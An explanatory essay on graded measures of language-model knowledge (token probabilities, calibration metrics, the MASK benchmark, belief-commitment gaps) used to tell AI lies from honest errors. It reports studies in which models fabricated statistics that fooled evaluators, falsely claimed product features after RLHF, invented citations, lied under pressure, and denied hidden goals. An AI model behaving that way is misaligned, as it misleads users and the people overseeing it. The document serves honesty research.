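# Token probabilities and self-assessed confidence as graded measures of what a language model knows

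## Why telling deception from error requires a measure of knowledge

A language model produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece from a list of options to which it has assigned probabilities. When the text is false, the model either had the correct information and produced something else, or lacked that information. Researchers who study deception in AI systems need to separate these cases, but they can seldom do so from the wording of an answer. Many use signals that vary by degree: the probabilities a model assigns to its own output, its judgement when asked whether an answer is true, and the confidence it states in words or numbers. Each is an imperfect estimate of what the model knows, in the limited sense of which claims it treats as true when nothing pushes it towards a different answer.

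*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) includes an answer that shows the difficulty of telling deception from error. In a question about a text on open-access publishing, the model had to choose whether redirecting funds to open-access journals could improve publications overall or would bring publishers more money. Before its developers trained it on human approval, it wrongly chose the second option and defended it with general remarks about lower costs. After the training, it chose the same option but opened with a block of economic statistics, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. A human evaluator approved this answer: "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

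The model may have registered that the first option was right and produced the statistics to support a claim it took to be false. Or it may have had no view, picked an option, and added the kind of support that had earned approval in training. The evaluator would have read the same words in either case, but the remedies differ. Better information, or permission to decline, may help a model that does not know the answer. Neither would do much for a model that knows the answer and misstates it, and such a model could score very well on a test of factual knowledge.

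### Lies, errors and guesses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) lists four conditions in the traditional definition of lying: a person makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to someone else, and intends that person to believe it. The statement does not have to be false. A politician who announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, is not lying even if no weapons exist. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, fascist guards press a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, to reveal where his comrade is hiding. Ibbieta sends them to the cemetery, thinking his comrade is elsewhere, but his comrade happens to be in the cemetery. Under the traditional definition, Ibbieta lied even though his statement was true.

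Guessing is harder to place. The encyclopedia also quotes an older formula, on which a lie is a statement by someone who "does not believe it" and wants others to. A speaker with no idea whether a claim is true does not believe it, but does not believe it false either. Someone who passes off a guess as fact would then be lying under the older formula and not under the traditional definition. Among people this is a marginal case. Among language models, which often produce a specific answer on weak grounds, it is probably a common one. Work on language models mostly takes the narrower reading, on which a lie is the assertion of something the speaker believes false. That leaves six cases:

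| The speaker's belief about the claim | The claim is false | The claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Believes it | Error | Honest and correct |
| Has no settled belief | Wrong guess | Lucky guess |
| Believes it false | Lie | Lie that happens to be true |

An accuracy test compares a model's claims with the facts, but whether the model is lying depends on what it believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) complain in *The MASK Benchmark* that developers often present accuracy tests as tests of honesty. Their own benchmark first establishes what a model takes to be true using a neutral prompt, meaning a question without pressure or incentive, and then checks whether the model contradicts that answer under pressure. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the accuracy of the models' beliefs and −0.60 with their honesty. A rising accuracy score is therefore poor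 evidence of rising honesty. The negative correlation does not show that scale causes lying, because models from different companies differ in more than compute.

A definition of lying can also assume knowledge without measuring it. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) defines the probability of hallucination as one minus the probability of a true answer, and the probability of lying as the same quantity when the model has an intent to lie. Both are rates of untrue answers, and the second is a rate of lying only on the assumption that the model knew the true answers to the test questions. If it did not know some of them, its honest mistakes would count as lies.

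Intention raises a further problem, since nobody has an agreed way to establish what a language model intends. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, set it aside and look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model itself believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence for belief:

- The text in front of the model clearly states the fact, as when a software tool has just returned it.
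- The model asserts the fact with high probability once the experimenter removes the pressure to deny it.
- The model did well on training data that it could hardly have fitted without absorbing the fact.

A model's words alone may not be enough to show whether it is lying. Researchers sometimes train a model to have a particular flaw so that they can study it, and call the result a model organism. Hollinsworth and colleagues had two model organisms deny having the same hidden goal. Only one of them had that goal, so its denial was a lie and the other's was honest. With the models' reasoning removed, the two transcripts had the same structure, and no reader could have labelled them correctly without knowing something about the models.

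### How a model comes to give one answer

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt *x*, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer *y*, made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, is the product of the probabilities at each step:

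p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes that token probabilities are the only confidence signal a model has by construction. Researchers have to elicit or interpret any other signal.

The choice of token usually involves chance, and a setting called the sampling temperature controls how much. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so they add to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, so Sydney comes out in about three runs of ten. A temperature of 0.5 makes them roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of Canberra approaches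 1.

A user who reads "Sydney" has seen one sample from a model that put twice as much probability on "Canberra", the correct answer. The same model, with the same probabilities, answered "Canberra" in another run. Calling the wrong answer a lie would be odd, but so would saying that the model knew nothing about the capital of Australia.

A base model, which developers have trained only to predict text, already makes mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues mathematically that the objectives of language-model training would lead to errors even if the training text contained none. In the paper's example, three popular models answered a question about the title of one researcher's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. A model that has learned what dissertation titles look like can produce one without having learned this one, so we can explain such an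 answer without assuming a motive to mislead.

Two kinds of further training turn a base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, the model learns the question-and-answer format by imitating selected examples. Preference training moves the model towards outputs that people prefer.

In the classic form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to give each answer a score. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, ties the scores to the choices:

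P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, people are equally likely to prefer either answer, and if A leads by two points, they would prefer A about 88% of the time. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually also keep the model close to a reference model, which is the version from which this stage started. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the reference model as the baseline. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model using the preference pairs themselves, without a separate reward model.

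Neither method has a separate term for truth. Truth counts to the extent that the people comparing answers notice and prefer it, and the calculation does not include what the model takes to be true.

### What rose after training, and what that leaves open

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes models better at convincing people than at being right. For question answering, they used a 7-billion-parameter model and questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. They trained the model with RLHF twice, once with a reward model built from general chat preferences and once with one built for the task. The model chose between two options and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it had chosen correctly. For programming, the reward was for passing the two easiest tests, and ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked.

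| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Question answering, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise cannot be due to a change in which questions it failed.

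The rise is large, but these numbers measure how evaluators' verdicts compare with the right answers, not what the model took to be true. If a reward favours convincing arguments, training will make them more likely, whether or not the model could have told that the conclusion was wrong. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It separated bad outputs from good ones almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the RLHF models. Those models may not have known which outputs were bad, or they may have known in a way that this particular probe could not detect.

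A later re-examination of the code makes ignorance a more likely explanation for the question-answering half. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training software had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of them lacked the information needed to answer (they used GPT-4o to judge this). The reward model saw no passage at all. Under these conditions, a model could learn to sound right without learning to be right. Chandna and colleagues gave the full text to both the model being trained and the reward model, switched to a newer language model that could handle longer texts, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose during training from 49% to 72%, and reward no longer rose while accuracy fell.

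Their repair is limited as evidence because they reran only the general-reward version and did not repeat the human study. When they put the shortened passages back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, yet the original pattern did not return, so the missing text cannot be the whole explanation. The original team's reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a second version of the critique. It defends the set-up as realistic because truncation is common in popular training software and real supervisors often have no time to check a long source. The set-up may be realistic, and evaluators may well face persuasive wrong answers in practice, but under those conditions the model mostly lacked the text from which it could have known better.

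An experiment can avoid this uncertainty by controlling what the model has been told. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, placed models in a virtual shop as sales assistants. The prompt stated that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, stated that it didn't, or left the matter open. Where the prompt had ruled the feature out, Llama-3-8b claimed it was present in 11.8% of cases before RLHF training aimed at immediate customer satisfaction, and in 67.9% afterwards. Where the prompt left the matter open, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

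Liang and colleagues call all of these claims deceptive, but only some are lies under the narrower definition. An assistant that asserts a feature its prompt has just denied is contradicting information it holds. The same model could use that information before RLHF, when it correctly reported that the feature was missing in 61.9% of cases. An assistant with no information about the feature is guessing that the product has what the customer wants. One round of training increased both kinds of claim, and a customer reading the sales pitch could not tell which kind they were reading. Because the reward was narrow and the model small, the rates are weak evidence about commercial assistants.

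Invented references raise the same problem. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to twelve openly available models at different stages of training and found that the rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with post-training. Asking for sources greatly increased fabrication in the post-trained models and slightly reduced it in the three base models. A third of the questions had no correct citation, so every reference a model gave for them was invented. Naboulsi makes no claim of deception and says that plain instruction-following could explain the results, since the models were asked for citations and produced them. The paper is a single-author company preprint whose checks relied on one human annotator, but its caution seems right, because knowing that a citation is fake does not settle whether the model had any representation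 of its being fake.

### Scoring a graded measure of knowledge

The Australian example suggests that "did the model know?" often has no yes-or-no answer. A belief score, an estimate between 0 and 1 of how likely the model takes a claim to be true, can represent the cases in between. A graded deception label would combine this score with how firmly the model asserted the claim. Before anyone relies on these numbers, someone has to check whether they are informative, and the standard checks require a confidence for each answer and a verdict on whether the answer was right.

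A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that 70% of the answers it assigns 70% confidence are correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers and guarantees nothing about any one of them. Base models tend to be fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but preference training tends to make calibration worse.

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the mismatch. It sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its group's share of the answers:

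ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |accuracy − confidence|

A model might give 100 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 at 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 in the first group and zero in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. With real data, the ECE also depends on where the analyst sets the boundaries between groups.

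The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A forecaster minimizes it, on average, only by reporting the true frequencies. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Adding the same amount to every confidence leaves AUROC unchanged, so a very overconfident model can still score well on it.

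These measures can give conflicting results. The model in the example got 130 of 200 answers right, or 65%. Suppose it reported 0.65 confidence for every answer instead of assessing each one separately. All 200 answers would fall into one group with confidence and accuracy both 0.65, so the ECE would be zero. The table compares that policy with the original confidences and with a corrected version that reports 0.7 for the first hundred answers and 0.6 for the second.

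| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (original) | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.555 |
| 0.65 for every answer | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 and 0.6 (corrected) | 0 | 0.225 | 0.555 |

The constant report beats the original confidences on ECE and even on the Brier score, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The original confidences, though poor, are more useful for deciding whether a model knew that a particular answer was false. The corrected version keeps their weak ranking and removes the overconfidence, and only the Brier score and AUROC distinguish it from the constant report.

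All three metrics compare confidence with the facts, whereas a lie depends on what the speaker believes. If a model has learned a popular misconception and gives it a probability of 0.95, its Brier score gets worse, yet that high probability is evidence that repeating the misconception was an honest error. Good results on these metrics therefore only indirectly support treating a confidence score as a measure of belief. A more direct test needs cases where the experimenter has independent evidence of what the model believed, as Liang and colleagues had when their prompt told the assistant that the feature was missing.

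## From a yes-or-no deception label to a graded one

The MASK benchmark gets its independent evidence of belief by asking a model about the same fact with and without pressure. Each of its 1,500 examples centres on a proposition with one open value, for instance that the US poverty rate in 2020 was, or was not, above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) A human writer supplies a pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate the value, perhaps because the text will go into a press statement or a grant proposal. Producing the label then takes four steps:

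1. The model responds to the pressure prompt.
2. The model answers three neutral prompts about the same proposition. If the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, it also answers two indirect questions about related details.
3. A second language model, acting as judge, reads each response and records which value it commits to, if any. A phrase such as "some people say" commits to nothing.
4. A program compares the recorded values.

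If the neutral answers disagree with each other, the model has "no belief" about the proposition. If the response under pressure commits to no value, it is evasive. Otherwise, the response is honest if its value matches that of the neutral answers and a lie if it differs. In one of the six types of scenario, Ren and colleagues skip the neutral prompts because the system prompt already gives the model the relevant fact.

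The procedure assumes that pressure changes what the model says but not what it believes. Ren and colleagues therefore excluded prompts that claimed there was new evidence, since a model might reasonably change its belief in response. They infer an intention to mislead from the scenario instead of testing for it, because anyone reading the press statement would take it as a claim of fact.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Evasive or no belief | Lie in at least one of ten runs | Accuracy of beliefs |
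|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.8% | 53.5% | 25.7% | 67.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 63.0% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 42.1% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 35.8% | 23.0% |

The "evasive or no belief" column is the remainder after subtracting honest answers and lies. No model in the full results is newer than February 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current assistants. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only model to answer honestly in more than a third of cases.

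Two checks suggest that the labels mostly capture what they are meant to. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated pipeline on 86.4% of them. They also took GPT-4o out of its role after it had answered and asked whether its answer had been truthful. Excluding evasive answers, its replies matched the labels 83.6% of the time. This second check is weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because the model could see its earlier answer and may have just fact-checked the text. An error rate of around one label in seven is tolerable for comparing models but high for judging a single answer.

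### What the yes-or-no label leaves out

The benchmark's honesty score is one minus the rate of lying, and examples without a belief stay in the total. A model can therefore score well by knowing very little. Llama 3.2 1B has the best honesty score in the full results, 86.9%, even though it gave an explicitly honest answer in only 13.9% of cases. Ren and colleagues noticed this problem and repeated their analysis without the no-belief examples. The negative correlation between training compute and honesty weakened, and it disappeared on the stricter measure, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten runs. The claim that larger models are less honest therefore depends partly on whether the analysis includes examples without a belief.

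The consistency check also reduces a model's degree of confidence to a pass or a fail. Suppose a model samples its answers independently, giving one value with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. All three neutral answers will agree in 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52% of attempts, so this fairly confident model is nearly as likely to fail the check as to pass it. A model split evenly between the two values will pass a quarter of the time by luck. The indirect questions should catch some of these lucky passes, but any that remain count as beliefs. The model's answer under pressure then has an even chance of looking like a lie.

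The judge simplifies the statement in a similar way. A cautious claim and an emphatic one can commit to the same value and get the same label, although a reader would rely much more on the emphatic one.

The binary label is still useful. It doesn't count uncertain cases as lies, so most guesses aren't labeled as deception. But many of the interesting cases are uncertain, and researchers who want to study them have to keep the numbers that the label discards.

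### Three ways to grade an assertion

The simplest grade is disbelief. If *b* is the belief score for the claim the model asserted, then

disbelief = 1 − b

The grade 1 − *b* requires only *b*, which could come from token probabilities, from asking the model whether the claim is true, or from a confidence it states. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) uses the third source. The model is told to rate how likely its answer is to be factually correct, regardless of how persuasively it put the answer. It chooses from ten categories, which are converted to 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Treating 1 − *b* as a grade of deception assumes that the pressure to deceive has not affected *b*. It also assumes that a low *b* means the model takes the claim to be false, which is a stronger condition than not taking it to be true.

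A second grade compares the asserted answer with the alternatives. Under a neutral prompt, the model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the grade is the lead of its favourite over the one it asserted under pressure:

G = p(favourite) − p(asserted)

G is zero if the model asserts the answer it favours most, and close to 1 only if it strongly favours one answer and asserts another. Calculating G requires a list of possible answers and a probability for each, which are easy to get for a multiple-choice question but hard to get for an essay. The calculation also assumes that the list contains the answer the model really favours and that the neutral prompt elicits it.

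The third grade brings in how firmly the model stands behind the claim. Asad and colleagues define the belief-commitment gap as

Γ = c − b

where *c* is the model's commitment. They ask how firmly it could defend the answer if someone challenged it, given how coherent and persuasive the case for it is and leaving aside whether it is true. Both scores use the ten categories, so Γ runs from −0.90 to 0.90. A positive gap means that the model reports itself readier to defend the claim than to vouch for it.

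Using Γ assumes that a model can tell these two questions apart, and that its readiness to defend a claim reflects how firmly it asserted the claim. The second assumption is weaker than the first. A good debater can honestly rate a case as easy to defend but unlikely to be true, which produces a large gap without any deception. Asad and colleagues add that neither report shows that the model has an internal belief or that it would hold its position if challenged. They collect both reports in the same response as the answer, so an instruction to deceive can still be in the model's context when it rates its own belief. They check for this by asking again in a fresh conversation. In their experiments, prompting could raise *c* with little change in *b*, so Γ can grow without a change in the model's view of the facts.

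### Four cases

Suppose a question has four options and the correct answer is B. In every case, the model asserts A under pressure, with so little hedging that its commitment score is 0.95. The cases differ only in the probabilities the model gives the options under a neutral prompt. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

| Case | Neutral probabilities | 1 − b | G | Γ with c = 0.95 | Chance that three neutral answers agree |
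|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing falsehood | A 0.02, B 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 86% |
| Ignorance | 0.25 each | 0.75 | 0 | 0.70 | 6% |
| Sincere error | A 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 73% |
| Leaning | A 0.30, B 0.60, C and D 0.05 each | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 24% |

All three grades give the knowing falsehood the highest score and the sincere error a low one, but they differ on the other two cases. Disbelief gives the pure guess 0.75 and the leaning case 0.70, so it ranks a model with no idea of the answer above one that rated the right answer most likely and asserted something else.

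This happens because disbelief depends on how many answers are possible. An even guess scores 0.5 with two options, 0.75 with four and 0.9 with ten. If a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 days, any date it names will score 0.997, which is higher than the knowing falsehood in the table. Language models make up answers most often on open questions about titles, dates and references, where a high disbelief score may only reflect the large number of possible answers.

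G avoids the problem because, when probability is spread evenly, there is no single most probable answer to conceal. With only two options, G adds little because it equals 1 − 2*b* when *b* is below one half and zero otherwise. The two measures differ substantially only when there are three or more options.

But G also has a weakness, because a model can know that a claim is false without knowing what is true. Suppose the model has ruled out A, giving it 0.01, and cannot choose between B, C and D, at 0.33 each. Asserting A is then about as clear a falsehood as the first case in the table. Disbelief is 0.99, but G is only 0.32, roughly the same as for leaning. An analyst needs both numbers, along with the number of options, because G alone would miss most of what the model knew and disbelief alone would not distinguish this case from a guess about a birthday.

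Chance can also produce a positive G. The model that put 0.6 on Canberra and 0.3 on Sydney will sometimes name Sydney without any pressure, and G is then 0.3. The leaning case has the same profile, so a single answer cannot show whether pressure had any effect. Repeating both the neutral prompt and the pressured one would help. If the model names A in three of ten neutral runs and nine of ten runs under pressure, the pressure probably accounts for most of the difference. If it names A in about three of ten runs under both prompts, sampling is enough to explain the results.

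Γ behaves much like disbelief when commitment is the same in every row, but when commitment varies, it also distinguishes hedged guesses from unhedged ones. A model that guesses A and reports a commitment of 0.25 has a gap of zero, while the same guess stated flatly has a gap of 0.70. Disbelief and G would give both guesses the same score.

The last column shows how a MASK-style consistency check would handle these cases if the model sampled each neutral answer independently. It would keep most knowing falsehoods and sincere errors and drop nearly all the guesses, as intended. It would also drop about three quarters of the leaning cases. All of these figures depend on the neutral probabilities being accurate, so an overconfident model would distort them.

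### Whether lies come in degrees

The grades measure something only if lying can come in degrees. Marsili (2014), in *Lying as a scalar phenomenon*, argues that people often lie when they are unsure, and that philosophers missed these lies because they long assumed that a speaker either believes a statement or believes it false. Suppose Erwin asks Niels whether Erwin's beloved cat is dead. Niels is 60% confident that it is, but says no. He has said the opposite of what he was inclined to think, but the traditional definition of lying does not count his answer as a lie because he doesn't outright believe that the cat is dead.

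Marsili considers two conditions that the philosopher Thomas Carson had suggested for how much a liar must doubt what they say. Under the stronger one, the speaker must believe the statement to be at least probably false. If "probably" means something like 75%, Niels again doesn't count as lying, and it is hard to see why the threshold should be 75%. The weaker condition requires only that the speaker does not believe the statement to be true. Niels then counts as lying, but so does a politician who is asked about LGBT rights, has no idea what the letters stand for, and replies that these rights are of central importance to his party. Marsili says that the politician is bullshitting rather than lying, in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without regard for whether what one says is true. Marsili proposes an intermediate condition, that the speaker must believe the statement more likely to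 be false than true.

On a yes-or-no question, this comparative condition matches G exactly, because G is above zero whenever *b* is below one half. The two can disagree on a question with more options, which the philosophical examples tend to hide. A model that gives each of four options 0.25 does, strictly speaking, regard A as more likely to be false than true, so Marsili's wording would make its guess a lie. That wording does not count the politician's statement as a lie, because he has never assessed it and so has no degree of belief in it. A language model doesn't show its ignorance this way, since it produces a probability for every option whether or not its training taught it anything about the question. A *b* of 0.25 may come from evidence against A or only from the existence of three alternatives, and the comparative condition needs something like G to distinguish the two.

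In a later example, from *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, Marsili imagines Kermit telling Elmo that there are chocolate cookies in the jar while giving this a probability of only 0.25. Kermit's disbelief is 0.75, the same as that of the model guessing among four options. But his G is 0.50, because he could have said that there are no cookies, which he thinks is three times as likely.

Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, objects that the comparative condition puts the boundary of lying in the wrong place. He argues that liars are blameworthy for the risk they impose on people who trust them, since people with inaccurate degrees of belief tend to act in ways that don't get them what they want. On his account, a speaker lies only if they expect a trusting listener to end up with a less accurate degree of belief than before. Krauss calls the expected loss of accuracy "expected epistemic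 damage". In his example, a speaker who is 51% confident in a claim asserts it flatly to someone who is at 50%, and the listener moves to 80%, further from what the speaker considers accurate. By Marsili's condition this cannot be a lie, since the speaker thinks the claim slightly more likely true than false, but Krauss considers the speaker blameworthy in the same way as a liar.

Krauss leaves open how to score accuracy. With the squared error behind the Brier score, the damage takes a simple form. Let *q₀* be the listener's confidence in the claim before the assertion and *q₁* the confidence afterwards. Then

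expected damage = (q₁ − b)² − (q₀ − b)² = (q₁ − q₀)(q₁ + q₀ − 2b)

For Krauss's speaker, this gives an expected damage of 0.3 × (1.3 − 1.02) = 0.084. A speaker who gave the claim a probability of 0.02 and produced the same change in the listener would expect damage of 0.378. Krauss's speaker therefore commits the same kind of fault to a smaller degree, as Krauss intends.

On the four-option question, his account ranks assertions in the same order as disbelief does, because the formula's expected damage for a given listener falls steadily as *b* rises. If the listener starts at 0.25 for A and moves to 0.80, the expected damage is 0.56 for the knowing falsehood, 0.30 for the guess and 0.25 for the leaning case. It is −0.41 for the sincere error, where the speaker expects the listener to benefit. Putting the guess above the leaning case, which made disbelief look like a crude measure, makes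 sense from the listener's side because the model that leans towards B still thinks A slightly more likely than the guessing model does.

*Lying, Accuracy, and Credence* (Benton 2018) gives three counterexamples to Krauss's condition as a definition of lying. If a listener is already certain of a falsehood, a speaker who knows better and repeats it cannot make the listener any worse off, so the repetition is not a lie under the condition. If the listener is only 90% confident in the falsehood, the same words are a lie. And if the speaker and the listener are both 80% confident in a claim, a speaker who asserts it and raises the listener's confidence should expect to make that confidence less accurate, and so meets the condition for lying while trying to tell the truth.

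Marsili accepts these objections and partly settles the dispute by separating the definition of a lie from the explanation of why lying is wrong. Most lies are wrong in two ways. They break a norm of sincerity, more or less severely depending on how false the speaker thinks the claim is, and they expose the listener to a false belief. Krauss's speaker at 51% is a borderline case about which intuitions differ, so it should carry little weight. That seems the better reading. A measure of insincerity and a measure of harm may therefore legitimately give the same answer different grades.

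They can even disagree about which of two lies is worse. *Lying, more or less* (Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer, 2020) uses a computer simulation to study graded lies and trust. It counts a statement as a partial lie if the speaker gives it a probability above zero and below one half and means to deceive. For example, a weatherman tells a partial lie if his models show a 30% chance of rain and he forecasts rain to keep the golf course empty. He will sometimes be right, and when he is wrong, he can point out that forecasts are uncertain, so his audience may trust him for longer than they would trust an outright liar.

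In the simulation, a magician tosses one of eleven coins with different biases and makes misleading predictions about the results. A player tries to work out which coin it is, revising both that opinion and their trust in the magician. Trpin and colleagues hypothesise from the results that partial lies do more damage in the long run than outright ones. They describe the simulations as exploratory, and the player is an idealised reasoner, so the hypothesis still has to be tested on people. But the mechanism is plausible and does not depend on the speaker's motive, since a source that is right often enough to keep its audience can mislead that audience for a long time.

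### A guess stated as fact

The disputed case for language models is the second row of the table, where the model had no view but asserted A as if it knew. This could be a weaker form of the fault in the first row or a different fault.

The single scale has some support. Benton observes that people think it worse to assert something very likely false than something 50% likely to be true, and worse to assert the latter than something very likely true. Krauss's account would explain this pattern by treating the guess as a lie that imposes a smaller risk. A monitoring system built on this view would need only *b* and a threshold.

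Marsili argues that a lie needs enough insincerity and enough commitment, and that more of one cannot replace the other. In Marsili's example, Pablo is uncertain whether it is raining in Madrid but tells Carmen that it is "definitely" raining. On Marsili's view, Pablo has overstated his evidence and is an unreliable source, but he is guessing or bullshitting rather than lying, because he hasn't said anything he believes to be false. If Pablo is instead sure that it is not raining and says "maybe it is raining", he has misled Carmen, but the claim is too weak to be a lie.

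Adding a hedge also shows how the cases differ. If the model with 0.25 on each option says "I'm guessing, but A", there is little to complain about, because the hedge removes the unwarranted certainty that was wrong with the original answer. If the model with 0.95 on B says the same words, it still misleads the reader, and it now also misrepresents its own state of knowledge. Only a different answer would fix the knowing falsehood, because the fault was choosing A. The leaning case has some of each fault. "Possibly A" would be accurate but incomplete, because it leaves out an option that the model considers twice as likely.

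So a confident guess is probably best treated as a separate fault, which can reasonably be called overstatement. This judgement concerns what to call the fault and how to fix it, not how much harm it does. In Krauss's calculation, the guess had higher expected damage than the leaning case, and acting on an invented drug dose is dangerous whichever fault produced it.

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) reaches a similar classification by a different route. It argues that preference training rewards the impression of reliability over evidence, so the resulting confident inventions are better described as indifference to truth than as deception. The argument is conceptual, and it goes too far in claiming that truth has no influence on the reward, since the people comparing answers do notice some errors. In its most useful example, a model answers fifty trivia questions with 70% confidence and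 gets 35 right, which is perfect calibration, but it phrases every answer as "The answer is X". DeVilling calls this communication deceptive, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's main thesis. The grades describe it more precisely. With *b* at 0.70 and *c* at 0.95, G is zero because the model concealed no better answer, and Γ is 0.25 because it claimed more certainty than it had.

Indifference to the truth is harder to establish than overstatement because no single answer can show it. A model that asserts A while giving it a probability of 0.25 may have been required to choose an answer. To establish indifference, a researcher would need many answers in which the model's claims do not vary with its beliefs. Liang and colleagues designed the Bullshit Index to measure this.

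Γ is similar to how philosophers now describe insincerity under uncertainty. In *Lying and Certainty*, Marsili defines insincerity as a significant discrepancy between a speaker's degree of belief and the degree the assertion expresses. He adds that the direction of the discrepancy matters. If a politician thinks it 75% likely that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction, saying "certainly" or "perhaps" would misstate his confidence by the same amount, but most people would find "certainly" more insincere and hear "perhaps" as caution. Γ preserves this difference only if it keeps its sign.

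However, subtraction allows the trade between commitment and insincerity that Marsili rules out. A model with a commitment of 0.95 and a belief of 0.55 has a gap of 0.40, and so does a model with a commitment of 0.45 and a belief of 0.05. The first overstates a claim it rates as more likely true than false, while the second weakly asserts a claim it rates as almost certainly false. A label that records only Γ cannot distinguish these cases, so it should also record *b* and *c*.

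Even with all the components, a score of 0.7 could describe either how far the assertion departs from the model's belief or how confident the researcher is that the model lied. Marsili points out that nobody calls one statement "more of a lie" than another, and that the speaker's sincerity varies instead. Disbelief, G and Γ all measure the size of the departure. The researcher's confidence that the model lied also depends on how accurate those measurements are. A researcher can be unsure about a blatant lie because *b* is noisy, or certain that a model slightly overstated its confidence because the measurement is very precise.

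## Reading knowledge from output probabilities

All three grades need a belief score, and the easiest way to get one is from the probabilities that a model already computes as it writes. The model does not have to report anything about itself. However, these probabilities describe what the model is likely to write, and pressure can change that, so researchers have to take the belief score from a neutral prompt.

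### Scoring one answer

On a multiple-choice question, the whole answer can be a single letter. The model also gives some probability to tokens that are not options, such as "The" or a line break, so the belief score for option A is its share of the probability on the letters:

b(A) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + p(D))

Yes-or-no questions work the same way. In an example from *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), a model is asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer, and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.70, "no" 0.20 and "he" 0.02. The wrong answer's share of the probability on "yes" and "no" is 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.78. This share doesn't show how much probability the two options had in total. A model that gave "yes" 0.007 and "no" 0.002 would get the same score, although it would almost certainly write something else, perhaps a refusal, so the total is worth recording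 as well.

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that large models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but most questions outside exams don't come with a list of answers. When the answer *a* to a question *q* is a name or a phrase, the obvious score is p(a | q), the product of the probabilities of its *n* tokens.

Each extra token multiplies the score by a number below 1, so long answers do badly. If every token has probability 0.9, a two-token answer scores 0.81 and a ten-token answer 0.35. Length normalisation removes this penalty by taking the geometric mean:

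p_norm(a | q) = p(a | q)^(1/n)

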